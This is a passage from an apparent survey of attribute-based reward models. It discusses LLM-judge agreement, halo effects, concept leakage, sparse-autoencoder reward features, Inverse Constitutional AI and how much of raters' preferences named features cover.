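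Exact matching is a harsh test, because a judge that is always one grade too strict would score zero even if it ranked every answer correctly. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. On HelpSteer2, it averaged 0.31 between judges and human grades, so the judges tracked quality to some extent, but it averaged 0.66 between pairs of judges. (These averages include Jev, a specialized classifier that returns probabilities instead of text.) Rao and Callison-Burch point out that noise in the human labels, or a strictness that all the judges share, could explain why the judges agreed more with each other than with the human grades.

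Different definitions could also contribute. The judges read criteria that Rao and Callison-Burch worded, while the human raters followed Nvidia's guidelines, which include completeness in correctness. A judge with a different definition of correctness would disagree with those raters even if it made no mistakes.

The judges also made many of the same errors. Across the nine sets, when Jev was wrong and most confident, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts repeated its wrong answer, compared with 50.3% if their errors were independent. Checking one model's attribute scores with another therefore catches fewer mistakes than it seems to. These figures pool the attributes in each set, so they don't show which scores match their names least.

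Halo effects occur in language models too, especially when one prompt asks for several scores. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve models grade 977 Portuguese practice essays on five skills. Good writers tend to do well on all five, so correlated scores alone don't prove a halo effect. Sunkavalli therefore used a statistical model to remove the variation in scores that essay quality and judge strictness could explain, then measured how strongly what remained of the five scores correlated. The average correlation was 0.26, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49 across the models.

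Asking for each skill in a separate prompt cut the median correlation from 0.31 to 0.16 among six cheaper models. It is unresolved whether language models show more halo than people. Sunkavalli's first comparison suggested that they might, but the models and the people graded different essays. When both graded the same English essays, no model showed more halo than the worse of the two human raters.

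This result favours scoring each attribute in a separate prompt, as Go and colleagues did, over scoring several at once, as Bravansky and colleagues did with five per prompt. Separate prompts don't make the scores accurate, though. Rao and Callison-Burch ran their judges both ways, and each time the judges agreed with one another more than with people.

Scores also depend on the wording of the instructions and the version of the model. Sunkavalli ranked the models from strictest to most lenient under two wordings of the grading instructions. The order hardly changed in Portuguese (a rank correlation of 0.89) but changed considerably in English (0.56). Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the Portuguese essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 did, on a 1,000-point scale.

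If a model is equally strict with every answer, its strictness cancels when one reward is subtracted from another, but not when a reward is compared with a fixed threshold. It also doesn't cancel if the model's strictness varies with the quality of the answer. On two of four English essay sets, Sunkavalli's models were harsher on good essays than on weak ones. When Go and colleagues reworded their attributes, they compared only the win rates of the final sum, which can stay steady while individual scores change.

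### Leakage

A score can predict preferences well because it contains information that doesn't belong to its attribute. Researchers who study concept bottleneck models, which are mostly image classifiers, call this leakage. These models score named concepts, such as "young" or "necktie", and then compute a label from those scores, usually with a weighted sum, so they have the same structure as an attribute-based reward model.

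*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that classifies photos of celebrities as male or female. The model's score for "young" encodes the name of a basketball team, which helps predict the label but has nothing to do with age.

A factuality score can leak in the same way. Suppose raters rank four answers to a prompt in the order shown in the table.

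| Answer | Factual? | Factuality score |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and polished | Yes | 0.9 |
| Accurate and plain | Yes | 0.7 |
| Inaccurate and polished | No | 0.4 |
| Inaccurate and plain | No | 0.2 |

With a cutoff at 0.5, the scorer is right about factuality every time. The true yes-or-no values order four of the six pairs as the raters did and tie on the other two, so breaking the ties at random would get five of six right on average. The graded score gets all six right because it also contains information about polish. A breakdown of the reward would show that the polished accurate answer scored higher on factuality than the plain one, although both are equally factual.

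*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) gives a formal definition. Let C be the true value of a concept, Ĉ the model's score for it, and Y the label. Task leakage occurs when

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In the example, Y is the raters' ranking. Leakage between concepts occurs when the score for one concept contains more information about another than the true values do, as when a factuality score reveals polish.

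Overall accuracy doesn't reveal whether a model's scores measure the concepts they are named for. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) compares pairs of models with similar evaluation scores but different amounts of leakage. Debole and colleagues found that a model could often predict the right label from low-quality concepts, and that concept scores learned from a vision-language model's labels could differ markedly from expert annotations. They also note that in some settings leakage made models more robust when a person corrected a concept by hand.

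Low leakage doesn't guarantee good explanations. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports task leakage of 0.0523 for a standard concept bottleneck model and 0.0017 for a variant called ECBM. But ECBM's leakage is low because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts.

One way to look for leakage is to round the graded scores to yes or no and see how much accuracy drops. This test is imperfect for reward models because rounding also discards real differences, such as that an answer with one small mistake is more factual than one with five. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) uses this comparison on a dataset of bird photos. It also examines models that represent each concept by a list of internal numbers, which predicted the label 5.3 points better than the displayed concept scores did, and 16.3 points better in a harder test. PrefPalette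 could have the same problem, since its weights also multiply internal states.

These measurements come from work outside language models, but the designs of reward models suggest where leakage is most likely. ArmoRM's 19 scores all draw on a black-box reward model, so each could include information about overall quality. A prompted scorer has no such training on the preference data, but a halo effect can still put information about overall quality into its scores. Rubrics with yes-or-no criteria leave less room for leakage because a single verdict can't also encode how polished an answer is, though polish can still sway a close verdict.

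### Features found first and named afterwards

*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reverses the usual order by finding features inside a language model first and having GPT-4o name them later. Its reward model, SARM, gets the features from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite a model's internal numbers as a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero. Researchers hope that each entry, or feature, will stand for one idea.

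Zhang and colleagues trained the autoencoder on ordinary web text, using the network's internal state from its middle layer at the end of each sentence. In the version built on the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3, the autoencoder turns 4,096 internal numbers into 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for any answer. They then discarded the network's upper half and trained the lower half, along with one weight per feature, on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The reward is the sum of each feature's activation times its weight, much like a compositional preference model with thousands of unnamed attributes.

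This structure did not reduce accuracy. SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for a black-box Skywork model of 7.5 billion parameters and 66.5 for ArmoRM. When the researchers replaced the pretrained autoencoder with a random layer of the same size, the score fell to 68.4.

To name a feature, the researchers collected texts that activated it and asked GPT-4o what they had in common. Some of the names fit loosely, even among the examples that the researchers chose to print:

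- "Ethical considerations" (positive weight) responds to advice never to request sensitive information by email, but also to a stock closing line inviting further questions.
- "Derogatory and offensive" (negative weight) responds to a mild joke about nationalities in a bar and to advice about living frugally under an alias.
- "Calculations and programming" and "General advice" (both positive) share one of their three example texts, a sentence about reusable code.

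Someone who read only the feature's name would think that SARM rewards ethical answers, but the feature may partly reward polite endings. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether people could use a feature's name to predict which new texts would activate it.

The researchers did test whether the features can control the reward. They chose the feature most closely associated with preferred answers on safety prompts and multiplied its weight by a constant. Rewards rose for good answers to other safety prompts and hardly changed for the remaining answers. This shows that the feature responds to safe answers, but it doesn't test whether the feature's name is accurate, because the researchers picked the feature by its activation statistics, not its name. They list as a limitation that the method "offers no guarantees that the features will align with human-desired concepts".

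Preference training may also change what a feature means. Zhang and colleagues froze the autoencoder but continued to train the layers that feed it, and those layers could learn to activate a useful feature on different inputs. GPT-4o named the features once this training was finished, so the names at least describe the final model.

### One name with several readings

Even a perfect scorer needs to know what an attribute's name means, and many names have more than one reasonable meaning. In *Let Me Clarify*, Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026) call this softness and define it as the extent to which a description allows several valid interpretations. In their school essay examples, "the ideas should be well argued" is much softer than "An essay should include an introduction, a body, and a conclusion."

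Sixty-two people each wrote down how they would interpret or measure ten such descriptions from a pool of 50. Two coders grouped together replies that would pick out the same essays. People who had not interpreted the descriptions tended to give higher softness ratings to those with more groups (rank correlation 0.73). The coders roughly agreed on how many readings a description had but disagreed substantially about which replies expressed the same reading.

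Holter and colleagues also estimate softness automatically. A language model writes ten ways of measuring the attribute, and a formula calculates how many are effectively distinct, from 1 if all ten are the same to 10 if none overlap. The estimates correlated with people's ratings at 0.74. Applied to a reward model, this method would probably give "helpfulness" a very high softness score and "says that limewater turns milky" a very low one. Specific criteria are easier to score faithfully, but each one covers much less of what makes an answer good.

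Attrify tries to reduce softness by asking the user questions before it turns a description into a small program that scores every essay. More detail didn't reliably help. Across 184 pairs of consecutive replies, softness rose in 85 cases and fell in 89. One participant who wanted strong reasoning then asked for empirical evidence, credible peer-reviewed sources and integrated findings. The softness estimate rose from 39 to 62 out of 100, because each of these requirements can be read in several ways.

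In a study with 32 participants, Holter and colleagues compared Attrify with an ordinary chat system that generated programs at every step. Participants accepted about nine in ten of the proposed programs with either system, although each proposal described what the program would compute. Of the programs, 63% relied on fixed word lists and another 26% on surface statistics. When the researchers ran the programs on 200 essays, more than a third returned zero for most essays. Participants nevertheless rated both systems above 4 out of 5 on average for control over and ownership of the attributes they had built.

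## Whether the attributes cover what raters value

Coverage is how much of what raters value the chosen attributes capture. It can be poor even if every score measures the attribute it is named for. For example, a reward model that scored only factuality would ignore everything else raters care about, even if its factuality scores were perfect.

Attributes cover what raters value if they include the reasons raters would give, even reasons that the comparisons never tested. A list of attributes can predict which answers raters pick without meeting this standard. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith, and others would want a secular one. If every candidate answer is secular, raters' choices can't reveal this difference,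 and a list with no attribute for religion could still predict every choice.

In *SpeechCritic* (2026), raters compared speech recordings overall and on five separate qualities. Their votes on the five qualities predicted the overall choice with 93.0% accuracy, but the paper notes that this does not show the five qualities are exhaustive. If the same people gave both kinds of judgment, a halo effect could also have raised the figure.

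*Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) is more optimistic. It collects criteria from preference data into one bank for use across all prompts. It expects a limited bank to be enough because the criteria that separate chosen from rejected answers come from a "fairly small and recurring vocabulary", such as factuality, completeness and safety. Whether that is true depends on which answers raters are given to compare, as well as which ones they choose.

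### Principles that explain people's choices

Constitutional AI has a language model judge answers by written principles. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) instead starts from people's choices and looks for a list of at most n principles that lets a language model reproduce as many of those choices as possible.

The search has five steps:

1. For each pair, a language model sees both answers and the person's choice, and proposes principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
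2. An algorithm groups similar principles into clusters.
3. The method keeps one principle at random from each cluster.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to the pairs and reports whether it favours one answer, the other or neither.
5. The method drops principles that don't help to reproduce people's choices, along with any that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect ones and keeps the top n.

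The testing and filtering steps matter most. When Findeis and colleagues left them out, performance fell on every dataset.

On AlpacaEval, a set of 648 comparisons, they drew principles from 65 pairs and tested them on 65 others. GPT-4o matched people's choices about as often with the principles as without them. This is weak evidence about coverage, because GPT-4o already shared most of the raters' tastes, and a single principle such as "choose the better answer" might have done as well. They therefore also reversed every choice, so that the principles had to describe unfamiliar tastes. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed choices on its own and 66% when given the principles.

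That is a large gain, but reversing GPT-4o's original choices would have given 73% agreement. The principles therefore captured less of these raters' taste than the original choices already did.

Findeis and colleagues stress that a principle can match people's choices without causing them, and that several different lists of principles may fit the same data equally well. Some of the lists for AlpacaEval included instructions for the judge to prefer verbose or redundant answers. The raters probably did not set out to reward those qualities, so such lists match their choices better than their values.

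Listing the right attributes isn't enough either. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) compared six sources of reusable criteria on four preference datasets. Five of the sources, including Inverse Constitutional AI, derive their criteria from people's choices. No source did best on every measure. Roy and colleagues point out that a criterion such as brevity can distinguish the two answers in many pairs even though the briefer answer is preferred only about half the time. Keeping only the criteria on which the preferred answer usually scored higher raised the accuracy of the language models using them from 65.0% to 68.6%.

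### Finding the differences before looking at the votes

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, a paper at the ICLR conference, look first for the ways in which answers differ and only then at which differences matter to raters. They applied their method to seven datasets, including HH-RLHF and Reddit comments from SHP. Three of the others matter most here:

- LMArena, also known as Chatbot Arena, is a website where visitors compare chatbots' answers to their own prompts.
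- PRISM contains conversations about values and controversial topics, in which people from varied backgrounds rated answers from 21 language models.
- Community Alignment is the dataset that Zhang and colleagues collected in five countries.

The method first uses an embedding model to turn each answer into a list of 1,536 numbers representing its content. It then subtracts one answer's list from the other's and trains a sparse autoencoder on the differences. SARM uses the same kind of network, but this one has only 32 features, of which about four are active for any pair. A feature's sign shows which answer has more of the property it represents. Each dataset has its own autoencoder, trained without the votes.

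GPT-5 then names each feature by reading five pairs in which the feature is strong and describing what separates the answers, for example "uses emojis". It does this five times with different pairs. GPT-5-mini checks each description on 300 other pairs by marking which answer fits it better. The correlation between these marks and the feature's values is the description's fidelity. The researchers keep the description with the highest fidelity and discard the feature if that fidelity is not statistically significant.

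On average, 19.6 of the 32 features passed, compared with 4.9 when principal components, a standard way of summarizing data, replaced the autoencoder. The test is an improvement on SARM, whose names nobody tested, but it is lenient. With 300 pairs, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass. The average fidelity was 0.33, so a typical description accounts for about a ninth of the variation in its feature. Movva and colleagues advise treating the names as starting points and reading examples before relying on them.

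Finally, a logistic regression for each feature estimates its effect on the votes:

P(first answer preferred) = σ(α + β × feature + γ × difference in length)

Here σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry formula, and β is the weight of interest. The length term keeps a feature such as "gives a detailed explanation" from getting credit for a general preference for longer answers. The researchers convert β into a change in win rate, which is −31 percentage points for refusals on LMArena. Because they shuffle the order of the answers, this means a refusal would win about 34.5% of comparisons against a non-refusal of the same length and lose about 65.5%.

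Repeating the procedure on HH-RLHF with a different embedding model or random seed produced similar features. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) applies much the same procedure to the preferences of language-model judges.

### Measurable and expressed preferences

Movva and colleagues distinguish a dataset's measurable preferences, which are the ways its paired answers differ, from its expressed preferences, which are the features that predict raters' votes. A preference can be expressed only if it is measurable, because a vote between two equally formal answers gives no information about formality.

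PRISM and Community Alignment show how much the preferences a dataset can measure depend on where its answers come from. Both projects asked people to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from many models, and its pairs mostly differ in tone and in whether the answer engages with a topic such as abortion at all. In Community Alignment, a single model was instructed to write several answers at once that represent diverse values, and the pairs differ in content, such as whether travel advice favours luxury or a small budget. Attributes discovered in PRISM would therefore include many about refusals and few about thrift, even if its raters had strong views on both.

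Zhang and colleagues measured how much the usual way of collecting answers leaves out. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person chose among four answers to each of 20 everyday prompts. Three answers represented the two ends and the middle of a value dimension, and the fourth was a language model's default answer. They analysed two dimensions from the World Values Survey, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression.

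In every country, people's choices spread widely over both dimensions, traditional to secular and survival to self-expression. The English answers of 21 language models nearly all fell at the secular, self-expressive end and matched only 41% of people's positions. Four answers sampled for a prompt in the usual way included at least one traditional answer 15% of the time and at least one survival answer 30% of the time. Asking the model to write four answers representing diverse values raised these figures to 60% and 53%.

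The diversity of the answers affects what a model can learn from them. Zhang and colleagues trained language models to favour each end of the two dimensions, using PRISM's prompts. Training on PRISM's own answers barely changed the models. With the more diverse answers, the trained models expressed the target value more strongly than the original models in about 70% to 90% of comparisons. GPT-4o both chose the preferred answers and judged the results, so the experiment doesn't measure what people want.

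The votes in Community Alignment suggest that the missing answers matter. Movva and colleagues report that answers promoting "traditional, cautious choices that respect authority" gained 17 points in win rate, and that this feature was active in 20% of pairs. Answers that avoided stressing heritage and history also gained 6 points, so the raters didn't favor tradition in general.

### How well the features predict votes

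To measure how well the features cover raters' choices, the researchers fitted a weighted sum of all the features to the votes and compared it with a black-box reward model that they fine-tuned from the three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. The features reached an average AUC of 0.672 and the reward model 0.766, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. The paper summarizes this as 67% of the reward model's gain over chance. These averages come from the five datasets in the table, out of seven in the study. The shares in the last column are calculated from the paper's AUC figures.

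| Dataset | 32 features | Full embedding | Reward model | Features' share of the reward model's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |
| Average | 0.672 | 0.703 | 0.766 | 67% |

Datasets vary widely around this average. On LMArena, a few dozen features predict votes almost as well as a reward model does, while on HH-RLHF they do only slightly better than guessing. A better reward model might also exist, which would make the features' share smaller, although a version with eight billion parameters did no better on the researchers' largest dataset.

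Movva and colleagues also compared their method with Inverse Constitutional AI, taking the top ten features from each on five datasets. Of their own 50 features, 43 had a statistically significant effect on votes after controlling for length and for one another, compared with 28 of the 50 principles from Inverse Constitutional AI. The principles tended to be broad, such as "directly answers the user's question with specifics", and they missed the LMArena voters' dislike of refusals. When they put both sets in one regression, some from each remained significant, so the two methods find partly different things.

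The rule that drops principles relevant to fewer than 10% of pairs may partly explain the difference. The two responses differ in whether they give a substantive answer about abortion in only 4% of PRISM's pairs, and in whether they comply with a violent or illegal request in 9% of HH-RLHF's. A short summary of a dataset can leave such cases out, but a reward model that ignored them would be unsafe to use.

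Three outside machine-learning researchers reviewed 47 of the features and found all of them interpretable and 41 helpful for understanding what people prefer. Their review does not show that the list is complete.

### The missing third

The full 1,536-number embedding achieves on average 77% of the reward model's gain. So about 10 of the 33 points that the features miss are lost in compressing the embedding into 32 features. The other 23 come from information that a weighted sum cannot get from the embedding, so adding more features of the same kind cannot recover them.

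Increasing the number of features from 32 to 128 did not improve AUC, although on Community Alignment it tripled the number of distinct features with reliable names, from 24 to 72. A lack of named features therefore probably doesn't explain the 10 points lost in compression. Lost detail is a likelier explanation, because the autoencoder describes each pair with about four active features and ignores slight differences that may add up. The loss from compression was negligible on PRISM and largest on HH-RLHF and Reddit.

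One possible cause of the other 23 points is that the features describe the answers without reference to the prompt. A clarifying question can be useful after a vague request and annoying after a clear one, but the feature is the same in both cases. When Movva and colleagues added terms that combine the prompt with the answer, the embedding's AUC on HH-RLHF rose from 0.647 to 0.674, closing about a fifth of the gap to the reward model, but the average gain across datasets was less than 0.01.

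Earlier results on HH-RLHF also suggest that the features lack context. In Bravansky and colleagues' test, the fourteen hand-picked attributes, scored by a GPT-4 model, predicted 68.9% of held-out choices. That accuracy would normally correspond to an AUC of at least 0.69, far above the discovered features' 0.587. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different samples of HH-RLHF, but it suggests that attributes with ordinary names can predict these choices much better if the scorer does more than compare embeddings.

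Another possible cause is interaction between attributes, as when raters like detail in correct answers but not in wrong ones. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) proves that assuming preferences are linear when they are not can distort the learned preferences, the ranking of items and the comparison of criteria. Its method can learn any preference function in which a higher score on a criterion never makes the verdict worse. It would still fail when raters judge a wrong answer to be worse for having more detail.

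A researcher can easily test for interactions by fitting a flexible model, such as a small neural network, to the same attribute scores. If it predicts choices better than the weighted sum, the scores contained information that the sum could not capture. If it does no better, any missing information probably isn't in the scores. *SpeechCritic* made a limited comparison of this kind, and the more flexible model was slightly less accurate (92.1% against 93.0%). Movva and colleagues fitted only weighted sums.

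The study mostly avoided correctness. The researchers removed questions with objectively right answers, such as mathematics and coding, because correctness may dominate votes on them and embeddings are unlikely to represent it. An answer that gives Sydney as the capital of Australia probably has nearly the same embedding as one that gives Canberra. The 67% therefore applies to subjective conversations, and the features would probably cover much less of the signal on factual questions. Some votes in the remaining conversations must still depend on whether an answer is true.

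To measure how much correctness contributes, someone could have experts check the facts in each answer, add their verdicts as an attribute and see how much of the gap closes. A small improvement would not necessarily mean that raters care little about correctness. The crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study missed most factual mistakes, so their votes could not reflect those mistakes however much they cared about the truth. In such a case, adding factuality would do little to explain raters' choices, even though it is essential to covering what they value.

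Another test is to add named attributes to a black-box model. Lan, Feng and colleagues (2025) did this in *AutoQual* for online reviews, not assistants' answers. A language model proposed features of a good review and wrote a program or a prompt to measure each one. The researchers then predicted readers' responses to each review from ten of these features, from a fine-tuned language model, or from both. The table shows the rank correlation between predicted and actual responses for three of the five collections.

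| Reviews | Ten features | Fine-tuned language model | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groceries | 0.719 | 0.677 | 0.792 |
| Mobile phones | 0.699 | 0.698 | 0.711 |
| Clothing | 0.628 | 0.782 | 0.801 |

Combining the two worked best on all five collections, so each had information that the other lacked. Features computed from an embedding, like those of Movva and colleagues, can't add information to that embedding, but attributes scored by a prompted language model can. If adding such attributes improved a reward model's accuracy, the accuracy of the reward model alone would be the wrong standard for coverage.

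None of these tests shows that a list is complete, because nobody has the full list of what real raters value. Researchers can check a list against a known answer only when they have created the preferences themselves. Findeis and colleagues built an artificial dataset with preferences for cats over dogs and lemon ice cream over raspberry, and their method recovered principles close to these. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* ran a controlled experiment with artificial cover letters, and its method recovered features significantly better than GPT-5.4 did when asked directly.

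### The reasons raters give

Judging whether attributes cover what raters value requires evidence about the raters' reasons. In Community Alignment, raters explained their choice in their own words for 44% of comparisons. The autoencoder wasn't given these explanations, so Movva and colleagues used them to check its features. For 5,000 pairs, GPT-5 judged whether the rater's explanation mentioned any of the pair's four active features. It found at least one match in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features chosen at random.

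The features do better than chance, but the 60.4% comes from lenient matching. The instructions to GPT-5 ignore direction, so a rater who liked an answer's discussion of AI counts as matching the feature "does not discuss AI". One match is also enough, even if the rater gave three reasons. The 33.3% for random features shows how easily a broad description can fit an explanation.

Nearly 40% of raters' explanations matched no active feature. Some are too vague to match anything, and people often can't report accurately why they made a choice. Others may give reasons that the features don't cover. One rater chose an answer because it was the most structured plot outline, but the strongest feature for that pair was about time management. Sorting the unmatched explanations by theme could help find missing attributes, but Movva and colleagues print only a few examples.

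*HEART* (2026), a benchmark of emotional-support conversations, compared the reasons people and language models gave for preferring one reply over another. The models followed the benchmark's rubric, while the human judges wrote their reasons without seeing it. When both preferred the same reply, their reasons agreed on 68% of the themes that the researchers coded, including themes that neither mentioned. The figure excludes cases where people and models disagreed, which are the most likely to reveal a value missing from the rubric.

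A feature can also predict votes well without being the reason for them. In Community Alignment, answers that stress environmental sustainability lose 34 points in win rate. The raters were probably not hostile to the environment, since 75% of them describe themselves as politically centre or left. Movva and colleagues looked at the pairs and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the prompt. For example, one answer recommended renting or buying second-hand to someone who had asked for stylish outfits for a formal event. Raters apparently disliked the irrelevance, which an attribute computed from the answer alone can't capture.

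When a model's answers are too similar, asking it for diverse values brings more values into the comparisons. But it also puts values into answers where nobody wanted them, and the votes then measure how people feel about a value when it distracts from their question.

### Datasets that disagree

Different datasets can support opposite conclusions about the same behaviour. The table gives the change in win rate, in percentage points, for features that Movva and colleagues found in each dataset.

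| Behaviour | In one dataset | In another |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing | LMArena: refusing the user's request, −31 | HH-RLHF: fulfilling violent or illegal requests, −14 |
| Being definite | Reddit: giving a definitive answer, +8 | PRISM: asserting definitive opinions, −8 |
| Tone | Reddit: informal language or slang, +7 | PRISM: neutral, formal tone, +9 |

Each dataset has its own autoencoder, so the features in each row are not identical. To compare the same features across datasets, the researchers also had GPT-5-mini look for twelve general features in 10,000 pairs from each dataset. The datasets still conflicted. Flippant jokes helped an answer on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it on HH-RLHF, and a critical stance helped on Reddit but hurt in Community Alignment.

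Some of these differences come more from the situation than from the people. LMArena's visitors write their own prompts, and the requests that triggered the refusal feature most strongly were often for sexual or otherwise toxic content. A person who has just asked for such content is likely to vote for the answer that provides it. Annotators who compare replies to a request for help with a crime probably don't want that help themselves, so the same person might vote differently in the two settings.

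Developers often mix preference datasets when they train a model. If a weighted sum has one weight for refusals, and the data favor refusals in some cases and penalize them in others, that weight may end up near zero. Refusals would then be on the list of attributes but barely affect the reward. In any test of predictive accuracy, this would look like poor coverage, but adding attributes would not fix it.

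High coverage of raters' choices isn't always desirable, because learning some of those choices can make a reward model less safe. Movva and colleagues took the LMArena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, reversed the votes on up to 1,000 of them and trained a reward model on the result. Its accuracy on the safety cases of RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing, to 46.2%. Its accuracy on the other categories did not change significantly.

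### Whose values the attributes cover

Even a list of attributes that fits a dataset perfectly reflects only that dataset's raters. HH-RLHF has 169,352 comparisons from 115 annotators. Community Alignment has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in five countries, and 66% of the comparisons are not in English. But Movva and colleagues removed its non-English conversations so that they and their expert reviewers could check the features, which excluded many of the raters the dataset was meant to include.

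Many annotators in Community Alignment rated enough conversations to study individually. The researchers therefore gave each of these annotators a separate weight on each feature, assumed that the weights were normally distributed, and estimated each feature's mean and standard deviation. Weights varied by far the most for the use of paragraphs instead of lists. The mean was −0.37, so most people preferred lists, but the standard deviation of 0.42 implies that about 18% of annotators preferred paragraphs. The same calculation for sustainability, with a mean of −0.28 and a standard deviation of 0.22, suggests that about one annotator in ten favours answers that stress it.

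A reward model with a single weight per feature serves those people badly, even though the feature is on its list. Giving each of the more active annotators a personal weight on paragraphs, learned from up to 16 of their conversations, improved AUC on their other votes by up to 1.1%. The gain is small, but it comes from personalizing only one feature. The researchers see an advantage in letting developers personalize formatting without personalizing political or moral features, which is difficult in a black-box model.

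Weights differed between groups as well as between individuals. Weights on cultural or spiritual reflections varied with annotators' politics, and weights on paragraphs varied with age, gender and education. The paper's table of group differences gives only significance levels, not the direction or size of the differences. In a dataset this large, a difference can be highly statistically significant and still too small to matter.

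Findeis and colleagues describe how some groups of people differ in what they prefer. In PRISM, people born in one region ranked the language model Mistral 7B unusually high, and the principles drawn from their choices favoured concise answers. People born in another region disliked Llama 2 7B, and their principles often asked for more detail. Each group's principles described its own choices better than the other group's. But the principles came from 30 pairs of answers for one group and 80 for the other, and the researchers tested them on those same pairs, so the better fit is partly guaranteed.

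Raters' expertise seems to make less difference than the choice of dataset. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann et al., 2025) measures how strongly raters' choices go along with various traits, on a scale from −1 to 1. In MultiPref, where experts, non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo judged the same pairs, the score for verbosity was 0.30 and 0.32 for two sets of expert ratings, 0.37 for both sets of non-expert ratings, and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo. On LMArena's data, it was only 0.16. The researchers compiled the list of traits by hand and call it "necessarily incomplete" because the number of possible traits is infinite.

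## What learned weights say about what people value

A weighted sum fitted to people's choices produces one number per attribute, and it is tempting to read those numbers as a list of what people care about. In their paper, Go and colleagues claim only that a weight indicates how important an attribute is "for predicting human preference judgements". Their blog post takes the weight to be the attribute's importance to the judgment itself, which is a stronger claim. Someone who builds a reward model from such weights has to go further still:

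1. The weight on an attribute is large.
2. So the attribute moves people's choices.
3. So people care about it.
4. So a reward model should reward it.

Each line can be true while the next is false. (For HelpSteer2 the argument can't even begin, because the researchers searched for weights instead of fitting them to choices.)

### The same choices with two scorers

Go and colleagues fitted the weights for HH-RLHF twice, using the same human choices and list of attributes and changing only the scorer. Some attributes are named after faults, but a high score on them is still good, so the table words them as merits.

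| Attribute | Weight, GPT-3.5 as scorer | Weight, Flan-T5 as scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.246 | 0.037 |
| Enough detail | 0.235 | 0.244 |
| Factuality | 0.187 | 0.227 |
| Readability | 0.184 | −0.120 |
| Length in tokens | 0.101 | 0.075 |
| Specificity | 0.094 | 0.106 |
| Not biased | 0.086 | 0.178 |
| Relevance | 0.071 | −0.056 |
| Easy to understand | 0.069 | 0.124 |
| Considers context | 0.043 | 0.420 |
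| Not too long | 0.016 | 0.081 |
| Not repetitive | 0.014 | 0.015 |
| Grasps the user's intent | −0.008 | 0.024 |
| Considers individual preferences | −0.056 | −0.042 |

The weight on readability is positive in one column and negative in the other, so the two columns don't settle whether these raters like readable answers. The weight on relevance also changes sign. Helpfulness drops from first place to ninth, and considering the user's context rises from tenth to first.

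The researchers describe the orders as "generally consistent, except for a few features". That is fair for detail, factuality and specificity, which have the same ranks and nearly the same weights in both columns, but it overstates the agreement across the whole list. The rank correlation between the two orders is about 0.27, and two unrelated orderings of fourteen items would often have a correlation at least that far from zero.

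Some of the disagreement comes from attributes that overlap. When two attributes mean nearly the same thing, the regression can divide the weight between them in many ways without predicting any worse. Adding up the weights of near-synonyms should then give similar sums in both columns, and for detail and specificity it does (0.329 and 0.350). For readability and ease of understanding, the sums are 0.253 and 0.004, so overlap doesn't explain all of the disagreement. The penalty on large weights may also contribute. One common kind splits weight between near-duplicates and another tends to put it all on one of them, and cross-validation could have picked a different kind for each scorer.

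Both models still picked good answers, so a weighted sum can be useful even when its weights misdescribe what the raters value. *Can Respondent-Level AI Measures Recover Individual and Group-Level Associations?* (2026) makes the same distinction for survey measures that AI systems produce. Its validity framework concerns how much of an outcome a measure explains, and doesn't guarantee that individual coefficients have the correct signs.

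### How length earns a weight that nobody gave it

A small example shows how a scorer's mistakes affect the learned weights. Suppose raters care only about correctness. Across the answers, correctness and length each have a variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.6 because longer answers tend to be the correct ones. The scorer's correctness score is true correctness plus independent noise with variance 1, so half of the score's variance is noise. Length has no noise because a computer counts it.

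Now fit the raters' value as a × (correctness score) + b × (length) by least squares. The best a and b satisfy two equations:

2a + 0.6b = 1

0.6a + b = 0.6

The solution is a = 0.39 and b = 0.37. Length gets almost the same weight as correctness, although no rater values it.

This is the right answer for prediction, because the regression uses both the noisy score and length, which carries some of the information about correctness that the score has lost. It is wrong only when someone interprets b as a preference for long answers. The table shows how the weight on length depends on the quality of the correctness score.

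| Correctness score | Weight on correctness | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.00 | 0 |
| One-fifth noise | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| Half noise | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Left out of the list | n/a | 0.60 |

Standardizing the scores, as Go and colleagues do, raises the weight on the half-noise score to 0.55 but leaves length at 0.37.

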